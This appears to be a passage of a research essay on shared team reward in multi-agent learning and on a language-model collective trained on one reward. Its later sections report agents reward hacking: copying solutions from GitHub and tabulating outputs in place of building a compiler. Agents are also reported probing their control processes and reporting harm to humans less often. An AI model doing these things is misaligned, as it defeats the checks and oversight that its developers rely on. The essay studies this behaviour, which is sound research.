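In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues trained teams of hiders and seekers to play hide-and-seek in a simulated 3D world. The hiders learned to lock away objects that the seekers needed, such as ramps for climbing over walls. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) describes the training as an arms race in which each phase required more sophisticated cooperation and tool use.

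Hide-and-seek is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so it rewards agents for hurting their opponents, as Dota 2 did. Locking away what outsiders need looks like acquisitiveness by the team, but a lone hider would have the same reason to lock away a ramp. We therefore can't tell from this behaviour what sharing the reward added. It does show that trained teams can discover coordinated ways to exclude others when they are rewarded for it.

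Melting Pot, a set of test games that Joel Leibo and colleagues released in 2021, places trained agents among unfamiliar ones. Many of the games are not zero-sum, but the main score is the trained agents' average return. A team could raise its score by taking from the unfamiliar agents, so the score alone doesn't measure how those agents fared.

### Thirty agents in a prisoner's dilemma

Radke and colleagues studied teams that were not in direct competition. They divided 30 agents into teams of equal size, and pairs of agents then played the prisoner's dilemma. When an agent cooperates, it loses *c* and its partner gains a larger amount *b*, so two cooperators earn *b* − *c* each. Defecting changes neither agent's payoff. Each agent trained on its team's average reward.

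The cost was always 1, and the benefit was 2, 5 or 10. An agent's partner was equally likely to come from any team, so with five teams of six, an agent met a teammate 20% of the time.

To work out when cooperation pays, Radke and colleagues considered an agent that knows the chance *v* of meeting a teammate but doesn't know which kind of partner it has drawn. Teammates split what the pair earns. Cooperating with a teammate therefore adds (*b* − *c*)/2 to the agent's reward, whatever the teammate does. Cooperating with an outsider costs it *c*, again whatever the outsider does. On average, cooperation pays if

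*v*(*b* − *c*)/2 − (1 − *v*)*c* ≥ 0

which simplifies to

*v* ≥ 2*c*/(*b* + *c*)

This calculation splits the payoff from a meeting with a teammate but counts the whole cost of helping an outsider against the agent. Radke (2023) explains in *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems* that both kinds of payoff went into the team's reward during training. In a team of *n*, helping a teammate therefore raises the team average by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and helping an outsider lowers it by *c*/*n*. When both payoffs are shared in this way, the condition becomes *v* ≥ *c*/*b*, which is easier to meet.

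| Benefit *b* | Needed *v*, published condition | Needed *v*, sharing every payoff | Behaviour towards outsiders with five teams (*v* = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | Defected |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Cooperated |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | Cooperated |

With five teams, agents learned to cooperate with teammates almost immediately, whether the benefit was 2 or 5. They defected on outsiders at a benefit of 2 and cooperated with them at 5, although the published condition favoured defection at both values. Under the adjusted condition, an agent would be exactly indifferent at a benefit of 5, so its cooperation there is less surprising.

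The pattern held beyond that case. At benefits of 5 and 10, every division into teams of two or more earned about as much as a single team of 30. The published condition favours defection in 7 of those 12 cases, and the adjusted one in 4.

### Why the teams helped outsiders

Neither condition applies to these agents, because they could see which team their partner belonged to and didn't need to treat everyone alike. Whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, an agent's team does best if the agent cooperates with every teammate and defects on every outsider. Helping an outsider always takes 1/6 of a point from each member of a team of six, so a larger benefit gives the team no more reason to help.

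Reciprocity could explain this behaviour, which Radke and colleagues compare to direct reciprocity between human groups. But the agents had little ability to reciprocate, because they saw only which team their partner belonged to, not its action or individual identity, and couldn't choose whom to play. A team's defection also wouldn't give its partners a new reason to defect, since refusing to help saves them the same amount whatever the other side does.

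Imperfect learning seems more likely. A later paper, *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2023), suggests that meetings with teammates give agents a strong signal to cooperate, and that averaging rewards makes the results of an action less variable. In a team of six, helping a teammate raises each member's reward by 0.17 points when the benefit is 2 and by 0.67 when it is 5, while helping an outsider lowers it by 0.17 in both cases. If agents partly apply what they learn from teammates to everyone, they should be more generous to outsiders when the benefit is larger, as they were.

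That can't be the whole explanation. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) gave each agent one teammate and let the two meet only 3% of the time. With a benefit of 5, the population still learned to cooperate. An agent that treated all partners alike should have learned to defect, because 97% of its encounters were with outsiders.

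The agents may have learned to cooperate partly because they all learn at once, so rewards rise as cooperation spreads. An agent may then associate its own cooperation with high rewards that came mainly from other agents' help. An agent trained on individual reward can more easily notice what it loses by helping, because it bears the whole loss. Team reward spreads that loss across teammates, which makes the mistake harder to correct. This explanation is a guess, but an experiment could test it by making one team defect throughout training. Agents that reciprocate should stop helping that team, while agents that wrongly credit their own cooperation for the high rewards might continue.

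The distinction matters for outsiders. If teams are generous because they haven't learned to exploit outsiders, better training could end the generosity.

The results still count against the view that acquisitiveness moves to the team. Agents without teammates learned to defect on everyone. At a benefit of 2, team reward left outsiders no worse off than individual reward would have, and at 5 it left them much better off. But defecting in this game means refusing to help. An agent can't seize something from an outsider the way the team in the opening orchard example did.

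### A team that leaves the cleaning to others

In Cleanup, teams can free-ride on outsiders' work. Radke and colleagues trained six agents as one team of six, two teams of three, three teams of two, or individuals with separate rewards, and repeated the training eight times for each arrangement. Agents earned more in both the two-team and three-team arrangements than in the single team of six, even though they had no stake in other teams' rewards.

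The agents divided the work best when they were split into two or three teams. Two agents then usually cleaned the river while four picked apples, which was the most productive arrangement. In a single team, four usually cleaned and two picked. When agents were rewarded individually, one typically cleaned while the other five free-rode, and few apples grew.

With three teams, two of them each supplied one cleaner. The third sent both its members to the orchard and relied on the other teams' cleaning. Suppose each of the four pickers collects 300 apples.

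| | Cleaners | Apples picked | Reward per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 1 | 300 | 150 |
| Second team | 1 | 300 | 150 |
| Third team | 0 | 600 | 300 |

The third team does no cleaning but gets half the crop. This outcome scores 0.83 on the equality measure from the last section. With two teams of three, each team can supply one cleaner and two pickers, so every agent earns 200 and equality is 1. These scores match the direction of the published result, in which three teams were less equal than two but more equal than agents rewarded individually.

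This is the clearest case in these experiments of a team behaving like a selfish individual. Shared reward led two teams to support one cleaner each, but gave the third team no reason to contribute once the river was clean enough.

"Taking" may be too strong a word for what the third team did. It didn't remove anything the other teams had already collected, and another cleaner would have lowered the total harvest, since two cleaners were enough. The two teams that cleaned were also better off than they would have been under individual reward, because so few apples grew there. The third team benefited from their cleaning, but they probably didn't lose by taking part.

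The agents could also punish others with a beam, but rarely did. In Cleanup, however, driving outsiders away can mean losing the agents that clean the river. Teams might behave differently in a game where outsiders only get in the way, such as the contest for a fixed prize described earlier.

### Counting outsiders' rewards

A developer who worries about harm to outsiders could add the outsiders' rewards to the team's training reward. Whether that stops the team from raiding them depends on how much damage the raid does and how much weight their rewards have.

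Suppose taking an apple gains the team 1 and costs outsiders *L* apples over time. If an outsider's apple counts *k* times as much as a member's, the team gains by taking unless

*kL* > 1

If a team takes an apple from a struggling patch, the neighbours might lose that apple and three later ones, so *L* = 4. Any *k* above 0.25 then makes the raid a net loss for the team. But if the patch recovers fully, the neighbours lose only what the team gains, and *L* = 1. Even if the team counted outsiders equally, with *k* = 1, it would only be indifferent about who gets that apple. A wider reward therefore discourages destruction more than it discourages simple transfers.

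Radke and colleagues' 2023 model provides a way to choose these weights. They call an agent's set of weights its credo. For an agent that belongs to one team, the reward is

*R* = ψ · own reward + φ · team average + ω · average of everyone

where the three weights ψ, φ and ω add up to 1. Without the team term, this is the reward-sharing formula from the opening section, with the whole population as the team.

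They tested the weights in Cleanup with three teams of two. The table shows how much different apples count towards an agent's reward under some settings, and the average reward per agent.

| Weights on self, team and everyone | Own apple | Teammate's apple | Outsider's apple | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 305.5 |
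| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 249.8 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 299.4 |

Full common interest, in the first row, produced more reward than pure self-interest, which produced the least. Adding a self weight of 0.2 to full common interest raised the reward by 33%. Under full common interest, four agents cleaned while two picked, and each cleaner earned enough from the shared harvest to have little reason to change. The self weight doubled the value of an apple to the agent that picked it, so two of the cleaners switched to picking. The two who kept cleaning were still enough.

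The SocialJax result described earlier is similar. Agents did best in Cleanup when a teammate's apple counted half as much as their own. In the best setting here, another agent's apple counted 0.4 times as much. By the rule above, an agent with that weight would leave an outsider's apple alone only if taking it made the outsider lose more than 2.5 apples. So the weights that produced the largest harvest would still permit a lot of taking in a game where agents could take from outsiders.

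Four of the five best settings gave most of the weight to the team. In some of them, including the one in the last row of the table, outsiders' rewards didn't count at all. The population reward in Cleanup could therefore be high even when agents gave no weight to outsiders' rewards, so a high population reward is poor evidence that they do.

Radke and colleagues also tried the weights in the prisoner's dilemma, with five teams of five and a benefit of 5. Helping a known outsider changes an agent's reward by

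−ψ*c* − φ*c*/5 + ω(*b* − *c*)/25

If the agent gives itself no extra weight and the cost is 1, it gains by helping only when ω is above about 0.56. Including everyone at a low weight would therefore leave a well-trained team's policy unchanged. With a self weight of 0.2, helping an outsider isn't worthwhile however the remaining weight is divided.

The trained agents were more generous than this. When the cost was 1 and partners came equally from every team, agents that trained only on their team's reward almost always cooperated with outsiders. With a self weight of 0.2 and a cost of 1, agents that gave most weight to their team cooperated more than agents that gave most weight to everyone. Widening the reward can therefore reduce cooperation in practice, even when it improves the incentive to cooperate.

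### Agents that set their own weights

Developers may not know which weights will work. In *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, Tilbury and Radke (2025) let agents learn the weights themselves. Each agent had one policy for acting in Cleanup and a second for choosing its credo. Every 96 episodes, the second policy could change the agent's weights, and it learned from the average reward that followed.

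Here, agents instead put part of their reward into a pool for their team and part into a pool for the whole population. Each agent receives a share of each pool in proportion to the weight it puts on that pool, so the pools never give out more than the agents put in.

Suppose a cleaner and a picker are teammates, and only the picker earns a reward, which is 10. Each agent's team weight is the share of its reward that it puts into a pool, which they divide in proportion to their weights. If both weights are 0.8, the pool holds 8 and they split it equally, so the cleaner ends up with 4 and the picker with 6. If the picker then lowers its weight to 0.2, the pool holds only 2, and the cleaner ends up with 1.6 and the picker with 8.4. The picker gains at once, although it may lose later if the cleaner stops cleaning.

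Tilbury and Radke started six agents, in three teams of two, with full sharing across the population. By adjusting their weights, the agents earned 34.2% more than a population that kept full sharing throughout. While adjusting, they earned slightly less than agents with a fixed team reward but divided the rewards more equally. When Tilbury and Radke gave the learned weights to new agents and kept those weights fixed, the new agents earned slightly more than agents with a fixed team reward and divided the rewards considerably more equally.

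These results suggest that a good arrangement doesn't need the same weights for every agent. They also suggest that widening the reward may not protect outsiders if agents control their own weights, because an agent will keep counting outsiders only while doing so raises its own adjusted reward. In Cleanup, agents have some reason to share because they depend on each other's work, but they wouldn't have that reason to share with neighbours who contribute nothing to the team.

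### Sharing by similarity

Rosseau and colleagues would replace the boundary between teammates and outsiders with a gradual scale. They give each agent a sequence of artificial genes. The similarity *h* of two agents is the fraction of positions at which their genes match, so agents with genes 1111 and 1110 have a similarity of 0.75. An agent then trains on its own reward plus everyone else's, each multiplied by the similarity between them:

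*r*ᵢ* = *r*ᵢ + Σ *h*ᵢⱼ *r*ⱼ

where the sum runs over the other agents *j*.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a partner is worthwhile if *hb* > *c*. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, which predicts that animals will help relatives when the benefit, multiplied by how closely they are related, exceeds the cost.

Rosseau and colleagues tested the reward with 64 agents, one for each possible sequence of six two-valued genes. Each agent could recognise its partners but couldn't see their genes. The agents learned to cooperate with partners whose similarity to them was above the threshold that the rule predicts. If the benefit is 5 times the cost, each agent should cooperate with the 56 others that share at least two of its genes and defect on the other 7. If the benefit is twice the cost, it should cooperate with the 21 that share at least four genes and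 defect on the 22 that share at most two, and it gains nothing either way with the 20 that share exactly three.

In another experiment, agents couldn't recognise their partners, so they had to treat them all alike. They cooperated more under the gene-based reward than under individual reward, especially when most of their connections were to agents with the same genes. They also cooperated more when the benefit was larger, as the teams in the prisoner's dilemma did.

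Because the scale is gradual, each agent gives some weight to the rewards of nearly all the others. With six genes, only one of an agent's 63 partners has no genes in common with it. But similarity protects an agent from waste more than from theft. If one agent takes an apple from another and causes no further damage, its adjusted reward rises by 1 − *h*, so it gains by taking from any agent that isn't genetically identical, including a close relative.

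Rosseau and colleagues expect scarcity to turn distant relatives into adversaries. They imagine a type of agent, A, that shares 60% of its genes with types B and C, while B and C share only 20% with each other. All three have a reason to help each other when food is plentiful, but when it runs short, any food a distant relative eats could have gone to a closer one. B and C might then fight, while A mediates between them or joins one against the other. They have not tested this yet, but plan to do so in a larger game in which agents gather food, fight and reproduce. If they are right, sharing reward by genetic similarity would protect outsiders least when resources are scarcest.

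### What a wider reward can't include

If the developer can identify the agents a team may harm and measure what they lose, widening the reward to include those losses gives the team a reason not to harm them, which an ordinary team reward does not. In the opening orchard example, the neighbours' lost harvest would lower the raiders' reward, and if that loss were weighted heavily enough, the raiders would gain nothing by raiding.

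Widening the reward is harder outside a small game. Radke and colleagues point out that companies build agents separately and that some groups will include people, so agents can't always share one reward. A developer has no ready-made number for a person's losses to add to an average, and people who will need the orchard years later have no score. However wide the team becomes, the developer has to choose whom to include and will leave someone out.

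Including the neighbours in the average reward doesn't guarantee them a share of the apples either, because the average doesn't depend on who eats them. If the total harvest stays the same, the team can eat every apple without lowering its reward. A developer who cares about the neighbours' income would need a fairness penalty that covers them too.

The environment receives no reward, so even a team that includes every agent in Harvest can strip the trees if it is as impatient as the owner who emptied the lake. The developer could add points for apples left on the trees, as Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues did in effect, but would then have to decide what a tree is worth apart from its harvest. That value can't be worked out from any agent's reward.

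The credit assignment problem remains. Radke, Larson and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the average reward gives an agent less information about its own actions as its team grows. An apple that one agent picks adds 1/*n* to the reward of a team of *n*, while the other members' successes and failures add noise. If those vary independently by similar amounts, an agent needs roughly *n* − 1 times as many trials to detect the effect of its own action as it would in a team of two, or about 100 times as many in a team of 101. Using the sum instead of the average wouldn't help, because it would increase the noise as much as the signal.

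In their experiments, having teammates helped at first, and then the results followed this pattern. In one simple game, an agent had to visit one place before anyone could collect a reward at another. A single agent reached 25.2% of the best possible reward and a pair reached 66.5%, but adding more agents helped little and then lowered the result. In Cleanup with everyone on one team, two of four agents cleaned the river, each covering a different part. With six agents, three cleaned, and two of them covered the same stretch. Agents that had to gather both food and water did best in teams of two to four.

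The most extreme result came in the prisoner's dilemma, where agents in teams of 30 chose between cooperating and defecting almost at random. The shared reward was meant to make them value their teammates' outcomes, but at that team size it left them unable to learn how to help one another.

Other training methods reduce this problem by working out how much each agent contributed to the team's reward. Radke, Larson and colleagues note that these methods require access to every agent's learning process and assume that all the agents share one goal. A developer can meet both conditions within its own team, but usually not with another company's agents or with people.

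## A language-model collective trained on one reward

Researchers tested most of the agents described so far in the games those agents had trained in. Those tests can't show whether agents that learned to share apples with their teammates would share other things, or share with anyone else. The three views imply different answers. If shared reward removes acquisitiveness, agents should also take less in settings very unlike their training. If it moves acquisitiveness to the team, they should favour whatever group they are in and take from everyone outside it. If the effect depends on how agents win resources, their behaviour should change with the rules of each new setting.

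The main evidence comes from Avalon-M1-Mini, a language model that Zarov and colleagues trained on a collective reward at the company General Reasoning. They saved ten versions of the model during training, called checkpoints, and tested them in games and scenarios it had not trained on.

### How the organisation works and learns

The model has 120 billion parameters, of which it uses 12 billion at a time. One copy plays the chief executive of a small organisation. It receives a task, writes a plan and hires up to eight specialists, such as a data engineer or an analyst. The specialists are copies of the same model with different instructions. All the copies share files and post to a message board, and each can read everything its teammates have read or written.

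Training went as follows:

1. Zarov and colleagues took an open model from the chip company NVIDIA and trained it to imitate 38,374 examples, which they had collected from another language model.
2. They drew a task from one of 147 environments, which include programming, mathematical proofs, betting and simulated businesses.
3. Sixteen organisations attempted the task separately. Each one's return was the total reward that its members collected before a deadline, which rose from two hours to just over five during training.
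4. They compared the sixteen returns and gave each organisation a single number, its advantage.
5. They applied that number to every token (a word or piece of a word) that any agent in the organisation had written. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.
6. They did this for 200 training steps, with hundreds of such groups in each step.

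For most environments, the advantage of organisation *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of all *R*) / (standard deviation of all *R*)

where *R* is the return. Take four organisations instead of sixteen, with returns of 10, 20, 20 and 30. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Every token in the best organisation gets 1.41, including the tokens of a specialist that spent five hours on something useless. Training makes no attempt to work out who earned the reward. Zarov and colleagues describe this as a simple baseline, and they needed large batches to make it work.

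The return isn't discounted, so a reward in the last minute counts as much as one in the first. The organisation is like a perfectly patient owner of the lake in the earlier example until the deadline, but has no reason to preserve anything beyond it.

About a fifth of the training runs used a single agent. Organisations produced around 90% of the tokens.

### Rewards for acquiring things

Some parts of the training encouraged agents to acquire things whether or not they shared a reward. Each organisation had a hiring budget and lost reward for every place it left unfilled. Zarov and colleagues added this penalty to force the model to learn in a team, but it also encouraged hiring staff a task might not need. On Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, the finished model solved 48.3% alone and 41.6% when it could hire eight specialists. Hiring for a job that one agent does better alone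 would fit the definition of acquisitiveness used here, but the penalty is enough to explain it.

Other environments rewarded the accumulation of money itself. For these, the advantage came from a different formula:

*A*ᵢ = (1/β) · [*W*ᵢ^β / (mean of all *W*^β) − 1]

where *W* is final wealth divided by starting wealth, and β is 0.2582. Suppose fifteen organisations end with the money they started with. If the sixteenth doubles its money, its advantage is about 0.7, and if it loses everything, its advantage is −3.9. (A scaling factor then multiplies all the advantages.) The formula therefore teaches agents to get richer while avoiding ruin. An agent that hoards afterwards may have learned to do so here and not from sharing its reward with others.

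In several environments where agents could lose reward as well as gain it, Zarov and colleagues also left runs that earned exactly zero out of training, to discourage inaction. The model therefore could not learn from its own runs that doing nothing can be better than losing money.

The reward did not penalise the use of computing power either. The deadline limited the longest chain of dependent work, so agents working in parallel added no time. On 11 of 12 benchmarks, an organisation that could hire eight specialists wrote four to eight times as many tokens as a single agent. Under these conditions, as described earlier, a team gains by adding any agent that raises its return.

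### Two other ways to train a team

Moonshot AI trained only the coordinator in Kimi K2.5 and left the helpers' weights fixed. Zarov and colleagues report that the developers chose this because they could not tell which agent had earned a shared reward, and because training all the agents together was unstable. Only the coordinator can therefore learn habits from the team's reward. If the helpers in such a system favoured their own group, they would have learned to do so elsewhere.

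In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company DeepSeek uses a reward that combines task success, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for slowness. The penalty is based on the total time taken by the longest chain of steps that had to wait for one another. If a lead agent works for 10 minutes and then three teammates work in parallel for 20, 30 and 30 minutes, the penalty covers 40 minutes, although the team did 90 minutes of work. Adding another teammate who works in parallel for 30 minutes would not increase the penalty and might increase the bonus.

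In a preliminary test, the team did better than a single agent at every deadline. Given eight hours to rebuild programs, the team came close to a perfect score in 30% of its attempts, and the single agent in 20%. But because the bonus rewards communication, a team trained this way might be helpful even if its members gained nothing from each other's success. Avalon-M1-Mini had no such bonus, so its behaviour towards teammates is more informative.

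### Help for teammates

The agents became much more helpful to each other during training. Zarov and colleagues counted the runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate, and the share rose from 10% at the start towards 60% near the end. In one late run, a specialist on a football-betting task looked in the shared files for a prediction model, found none, and messaged an offer of help to the teammate who was building one.

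The runs also grew longer, from an average of 1.3 hours to 2.5, which gave agents more time to make offers. That explains only a small part of the rise. If agents had kept offering at the same rate per hour, the share would have gone from 10% to about 18%.

Under a collective reward, an agent benefits from helping a teammate, so all three views predict this result. The full-time cleaners in Cleanup behaved similarly, working so that others could eat. The games that followed are more useful for telling the views apart because each agent had something of its own to keep.

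### Fishing, hunting and giving

Eight or so copies of the model played each game, and Zarov and colleagues repeated each scenario about 30 times at every checkpoint.

In the fishing scenario, agents requested a catch from a common stock after learning how much they could take without depleting it. At every checkpoint, their requests were between 1.00 and 1.06 times that quota, and the stock never collapsed. This is the study's best sign of restraint towards the environment, but it is weak because the agents had been told the quota. They didn't have to work out that the resource needed protecting, as the agents in Harvest did. Requests were also highest at the final checkpoint, and a small excess can take a long time to deplete a stock. If a fleet took 6% more than the largest sustainable catch from the lake in the earlier example, starting with the lake half full, it would need more than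 50 steps to empty it.

In the public goods game, each agent divides an endowment between itself and a common pot that benefits everyone. The group does best if all give everything, but each agent does better by keeping its own share. Giving depended heavily on enforcement:

| | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share given, no punishment | 49% | 81% | 31% | 51% |
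| Share given, with punishment | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |

Without punishment, agents at every checkpoint began generously. From step 150, however, giving usually faded as the game went on, and in 71% of runs nobody gave anything in the last round, compared with 23% at step 100. An agent has least reason to give in the last round, since nobody can return the favour. The partial recovery returned giving to its step 50 level, so there was no lasting change over the whole period.

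In the stag hunt, which tests trust, agents that hunt the stag earn more than they could alone if at least six of the eight join in. An agent that hunts a hare gets 4 game tokens whatever the others do. Over training, the share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. More agents wrote about the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but they did not write more about their own interests.

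Their caution may have been sensible. Suppose a successful hunt gives each hunter a reward of 10, a figure invented for illustration. Hunting the stag is then worthwhile only if there is more than a 40% chance that at least five of the other seven join. If each of them hunts the stag with a probability of 98%, that chance is nearly 100%. At 56%, it falls to about 34%, and the hare is the better choice. Agents that expect others to be careful can therefore discourage each other from cooperating, although none of them has become greedier. An agent's choice in this game reflects its expectations as much as what it wants.

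Another scenario put eight agents in a crew with a limited supply of air, which would last only if two of them left and died. Before the final checkpoint, enough agents left in every run, and unnecessary deaths mostly became rarer, falling from 0.73 per run at step 50 to 0.30 or fewer from step 150. In 2 of the 30 runs at the final checkpoint, the crew drew lots, most of those chosen refused to go, and the air ran out with six or seven agents still aboard. Two runs are too few to show a trend.

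### Two groups and one pool

The most relevant scenario divided eight agents into teams. An agent could keep its game tokens, give them to its own team, spend them against the other team, or put them in a pool that benefited all eight.

At step 50, agents spent 56% of their tokens against the other team. That share fell to about 2% at steps 150 to 165, then rose to 10–12% at steps 180 to 200. Over the same period, the share that agents kept for themselves rose from 20% to 47–58%. The pool for everybody never received more than 1%. By subtraction, each agent's own team received about 24% at step 50 and roughly 30% to 50% later.

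The fall in hostility counts against the simplest version of the view that acquisitiveness moves to the team. After another 100 or more steps of training on team reward, a model became far less likely to harm another team. The people in Halevy's experiment also mostly avoided harming the other team. But spending tokens to hurt another team isn't the same as taking from it. Zarov and colleagues call the behaviour spite, which suggests that it didn't make the agent's own team richer. An agent that wanted as much as possible for itself or its team would also learn to stop wasting tokens that way.

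The other choices show little sign that acquisitiveness went away. Of the tokens they saved, agents kept about half or more and gave most of the rest to their own team rather than the common pool. The rise in keeping fits neither general view well, because an agent that had lost its acquisitiveness should keep less, and one that had transferred it to the team should give its tokens to the team. The rise makes more sense if the agents adjusted to a game that, unlike their training, gave each of them its own tokens.

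The outsiders here were copies of the same model, facing the same choice. The results don't show how Avalon-M1-Mini would treat people or other companies' models, which are outsiders in a stronger sense.

### Taking more than the task allowed

Behaviour during training is a different kind of evidence, because the agents could gain real reward by breaking the rules. Zarov and colleagues checked tens of thousands of runs at a time for rule-breaking.

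The agents mostly took answers. After the researchers removed the solutions from the history of one set of programming tasks, 24 of 66 runs fetched the original code or its correction from the website GitHub. Those runs scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the others. An organisation that had to write a database server in one programming language wrote a thin wrapper around a server written in another. One agent that had to build a compiler, a program that translates code, instead made a table of the right outputs. It scored 1,247, more than four times the best legitimate score.

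In 25 environments, some agents also tested the system that ran them by trying to stop or trace its control processes, or by moving its system files. Each attempt ended the agent's own run. Zarov and colleagues found no agent that obtained passwords or other credentials, and they report no attempt to seize computing power or money from outside the task.

The model in these findings takes what it can reach when that raises its reward. Single agents also exploit badly designed rewards, so the findings don't show that sharing the reward caused this behavior. Zarov and colleagues, citing Zhou and Freeman's work on self-copying models, worried about an incentive to seize resources. That incentive would require something that outsiders lose when the team takes it, whereas an answer that an agent copies from GitHub is still there for everyone else.

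Cheating may also have affected the later games. A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Zarov and colleagues cite, found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. Some of the apparent effect of collective reward in the scenarios could therefore come from the cheating.

### Refusing to do harm, and not reporting it

Three more scenarios tested whether agents would act against people. In one, they could take control from a human committee. In another, engineers had to decide whether to sign a falsified safety report for a product that could catch fire. In the last, modelled on the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, other agents pressed the agents being tested to join a cyberattack and claim credit for a task that nobody could solve.

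| Scenario | Harmful act | Reported to humans, step 50 | Later reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | No agent in 300 runs | 100% of runs | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| Safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused to sign | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |
| Cyberattack | No agent broke into the simulated target | 77% of runs | 20% at step 100, 0–3% from step 150, 0% from step 186 |

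The refusals are reassuring, but the number of runs limits how much they show. If an act has a 1% chance of occurring in each run, there is about a one-in-twenty chance that it never appears in 300 runs. With 30 runs at a single checkpoint, even an act with a 9% chance could go unnoticed. The safety report is the most relevant to acquisitiveness because at least one engineer wrote that it would give up a bonus by refusing to sign, whereas an agent that took whatever it could get would have signed.

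Reporting fell and did not recover in two of the three scenarios, although nearly all agents still recognised that something was wrong. In the cyberattack scenario, the share of runs in which any agent considered telling the evaluation staff stayed at 97% or more until step 180, then dropped to 70% by step 200. Zarov and colleagues call this insularity. They suggest that agents reported less because training never rewarded them for reporting to anyone outside the organisation, but say their experiments don't establish the cause.

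The explanation resembles the argument that acquisitiveness moves to the team. If a team reward gives agents no reason to spare outsiders, it also gives them no reason to warn them. Training also gave the agents a lot of practice at communicating with each other. In the examples Zarov and colleagues quote, agents object clearly to the harmful plan, but they do so on the organisation's own message board. An agent that has learned to solve every problem by writing to a colleague may do the same when it should contact an inspector.

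But insularity is probably a separate effect. Agents don't gain or hold anything by failing to report, and they stopped reporting over the same period that they stopped spending tokens against the other team. If both changes came from growing devotion to the group, hostility towards outsiders should have risen, or at least stayed level. A reward for one agent working alone would also not reward reporting, so the same decline could occur without a team. Zarov and colleagues mention earlier research in which single agents reported wrongdoing less often when their task was more complex or when they had other ways to respond. Groups may also report less if every member assumes that somebody else will.

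In the safety-report scenario, the share of engineers who reported rose from under 40% at step 170 to 68% at step 190, although the reward did not change. This recovery is hard to explain under any hypothesis, and a steady pull towards the group would not reverse so quickly.

Insularity still matters for acquisitiveness in practice, because an organisation that refuses to steal but never reports theft protects outsiders less than one that reports it too. Failing to report also makes it harder for a developer to discover that another part of the system has started taking things. Rewarding agents for reporting, which Zarov and colleagues plan to try, would help identify the cause. If reporting recovers and nothing else changes, the insularity comes from a gap in the reward rather than a wider preference for the group.

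### Shared weights or shared reward

Every member of the organisation ran on the same weights and could read the others' work. As with OpenAI Five, it is therefore unclear how much of their behaviour comes from the shared reward.

Sharing weights can by itself change how agents cooperate. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators earned 1 each and two defectors earned 0. If only one cooperated, it lost *D* and the defector earned 1 + *D*, with *D* between 0 and 1. Each agent received only its own average payoff, but one small network chose the actions of all 900 and learned from all their experience.

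Cooperation collapsed as the agents chose more of their actions at random during early training. The collapse was worst when the payoff for defecting was highest. The network's internal patterns for cooperating and defecting had become hard to tell apart. The problem eased when Weng and Lee randomly divided the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, even though the payoffs were the same. It also eased when they told the agents how far training had progressed.

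Their network had a single layer of 96 units and saw only the last move of the agent and its neighbours. A language model has far more capacity to distinguish situations, so the same collapse need not occur in Avalon-M1-Mini. But the experiment shows that sharing weights can destroy cooperation even when the rewards stay the same. The rise and fall of giving in the public goods game and the steady decline of cooperation in the stag hunt could have a similar cause, since the reward did not change in either game.

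Shared weights could also make the model look more cooperative than its reward alone would make it. Copies that reason alike can predict each other, and a habit that helps in one role spreads immediately to all the others. The OpenSocialJax results showed that identical weights don't guarantee cooperation, but those models weren't trained on the games, so the results don't establish how sharing weights affects cooperation during training.

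A clean test would train four versions of the organisation, one for each combination of shared or separate weights and team or individual reward. The versions with separate weights would need nine large models instead of one, which would take far more computing resources. Testing the effect of reward alone needs only one set of weights. It would mean training the same organisation again with each agent's advantage based on what that agent earned itself. The software that Zarov and colleagues built already records which agent's action earned each reward. If hostility to the other team fell as far as it did under team reward, the collective reward could not be the reason.

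Zarov and colleagues also lacked the computing power to train a single agent for comparison on the same tasks with the same resources. The scenario results don't include the model before reinforcement learning, since the earliest checkpoint is step 50. The 56% of tokens that agents used against the other team could have come from the base model, from the examples it imitated, or from the first 50 steps. The later results might be an effect of team reward or of any long training on difficult tasks.

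### What the collective's behaviour says about each view

The fishing scenario, the fall in spite and the refusal to sign a false safety report for a bonus give some support to the view that shared reward removes acquisitiveness. But each has another good explanation. The fishers knew the quota, spite wastes tokens, and a language model may refuse to falsify a safety report because of what it learned from human writing before this training. Agents also kept a larger share of their tokens and gave almost nothing to the pool for everyone, which is evidence against the view.

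The view that acquisitiveness moves to the team correctly predicts that agents would help teammates more and gain more tokens for their own side. But the agents also stopped attacking the other side, which contradicts this view if hostility served the team. If hostility brought the team nothing, the view makes no prediction about it, so the result is little evidence either way.

The clearest pattern is that giving depended on circumstances. The same checkpoints gave nearly everything when others could punish them and much less when nobody could. Zarov and colleagues similarly conclude that cooperation lasted when something enforced it or when it was advantageous within the game, and declined when it relied on trust. This broadly fits the third view, but no scenario tested that view's more specific claim that shared reward increases taking where a team can seize something together and all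 its members benefit.

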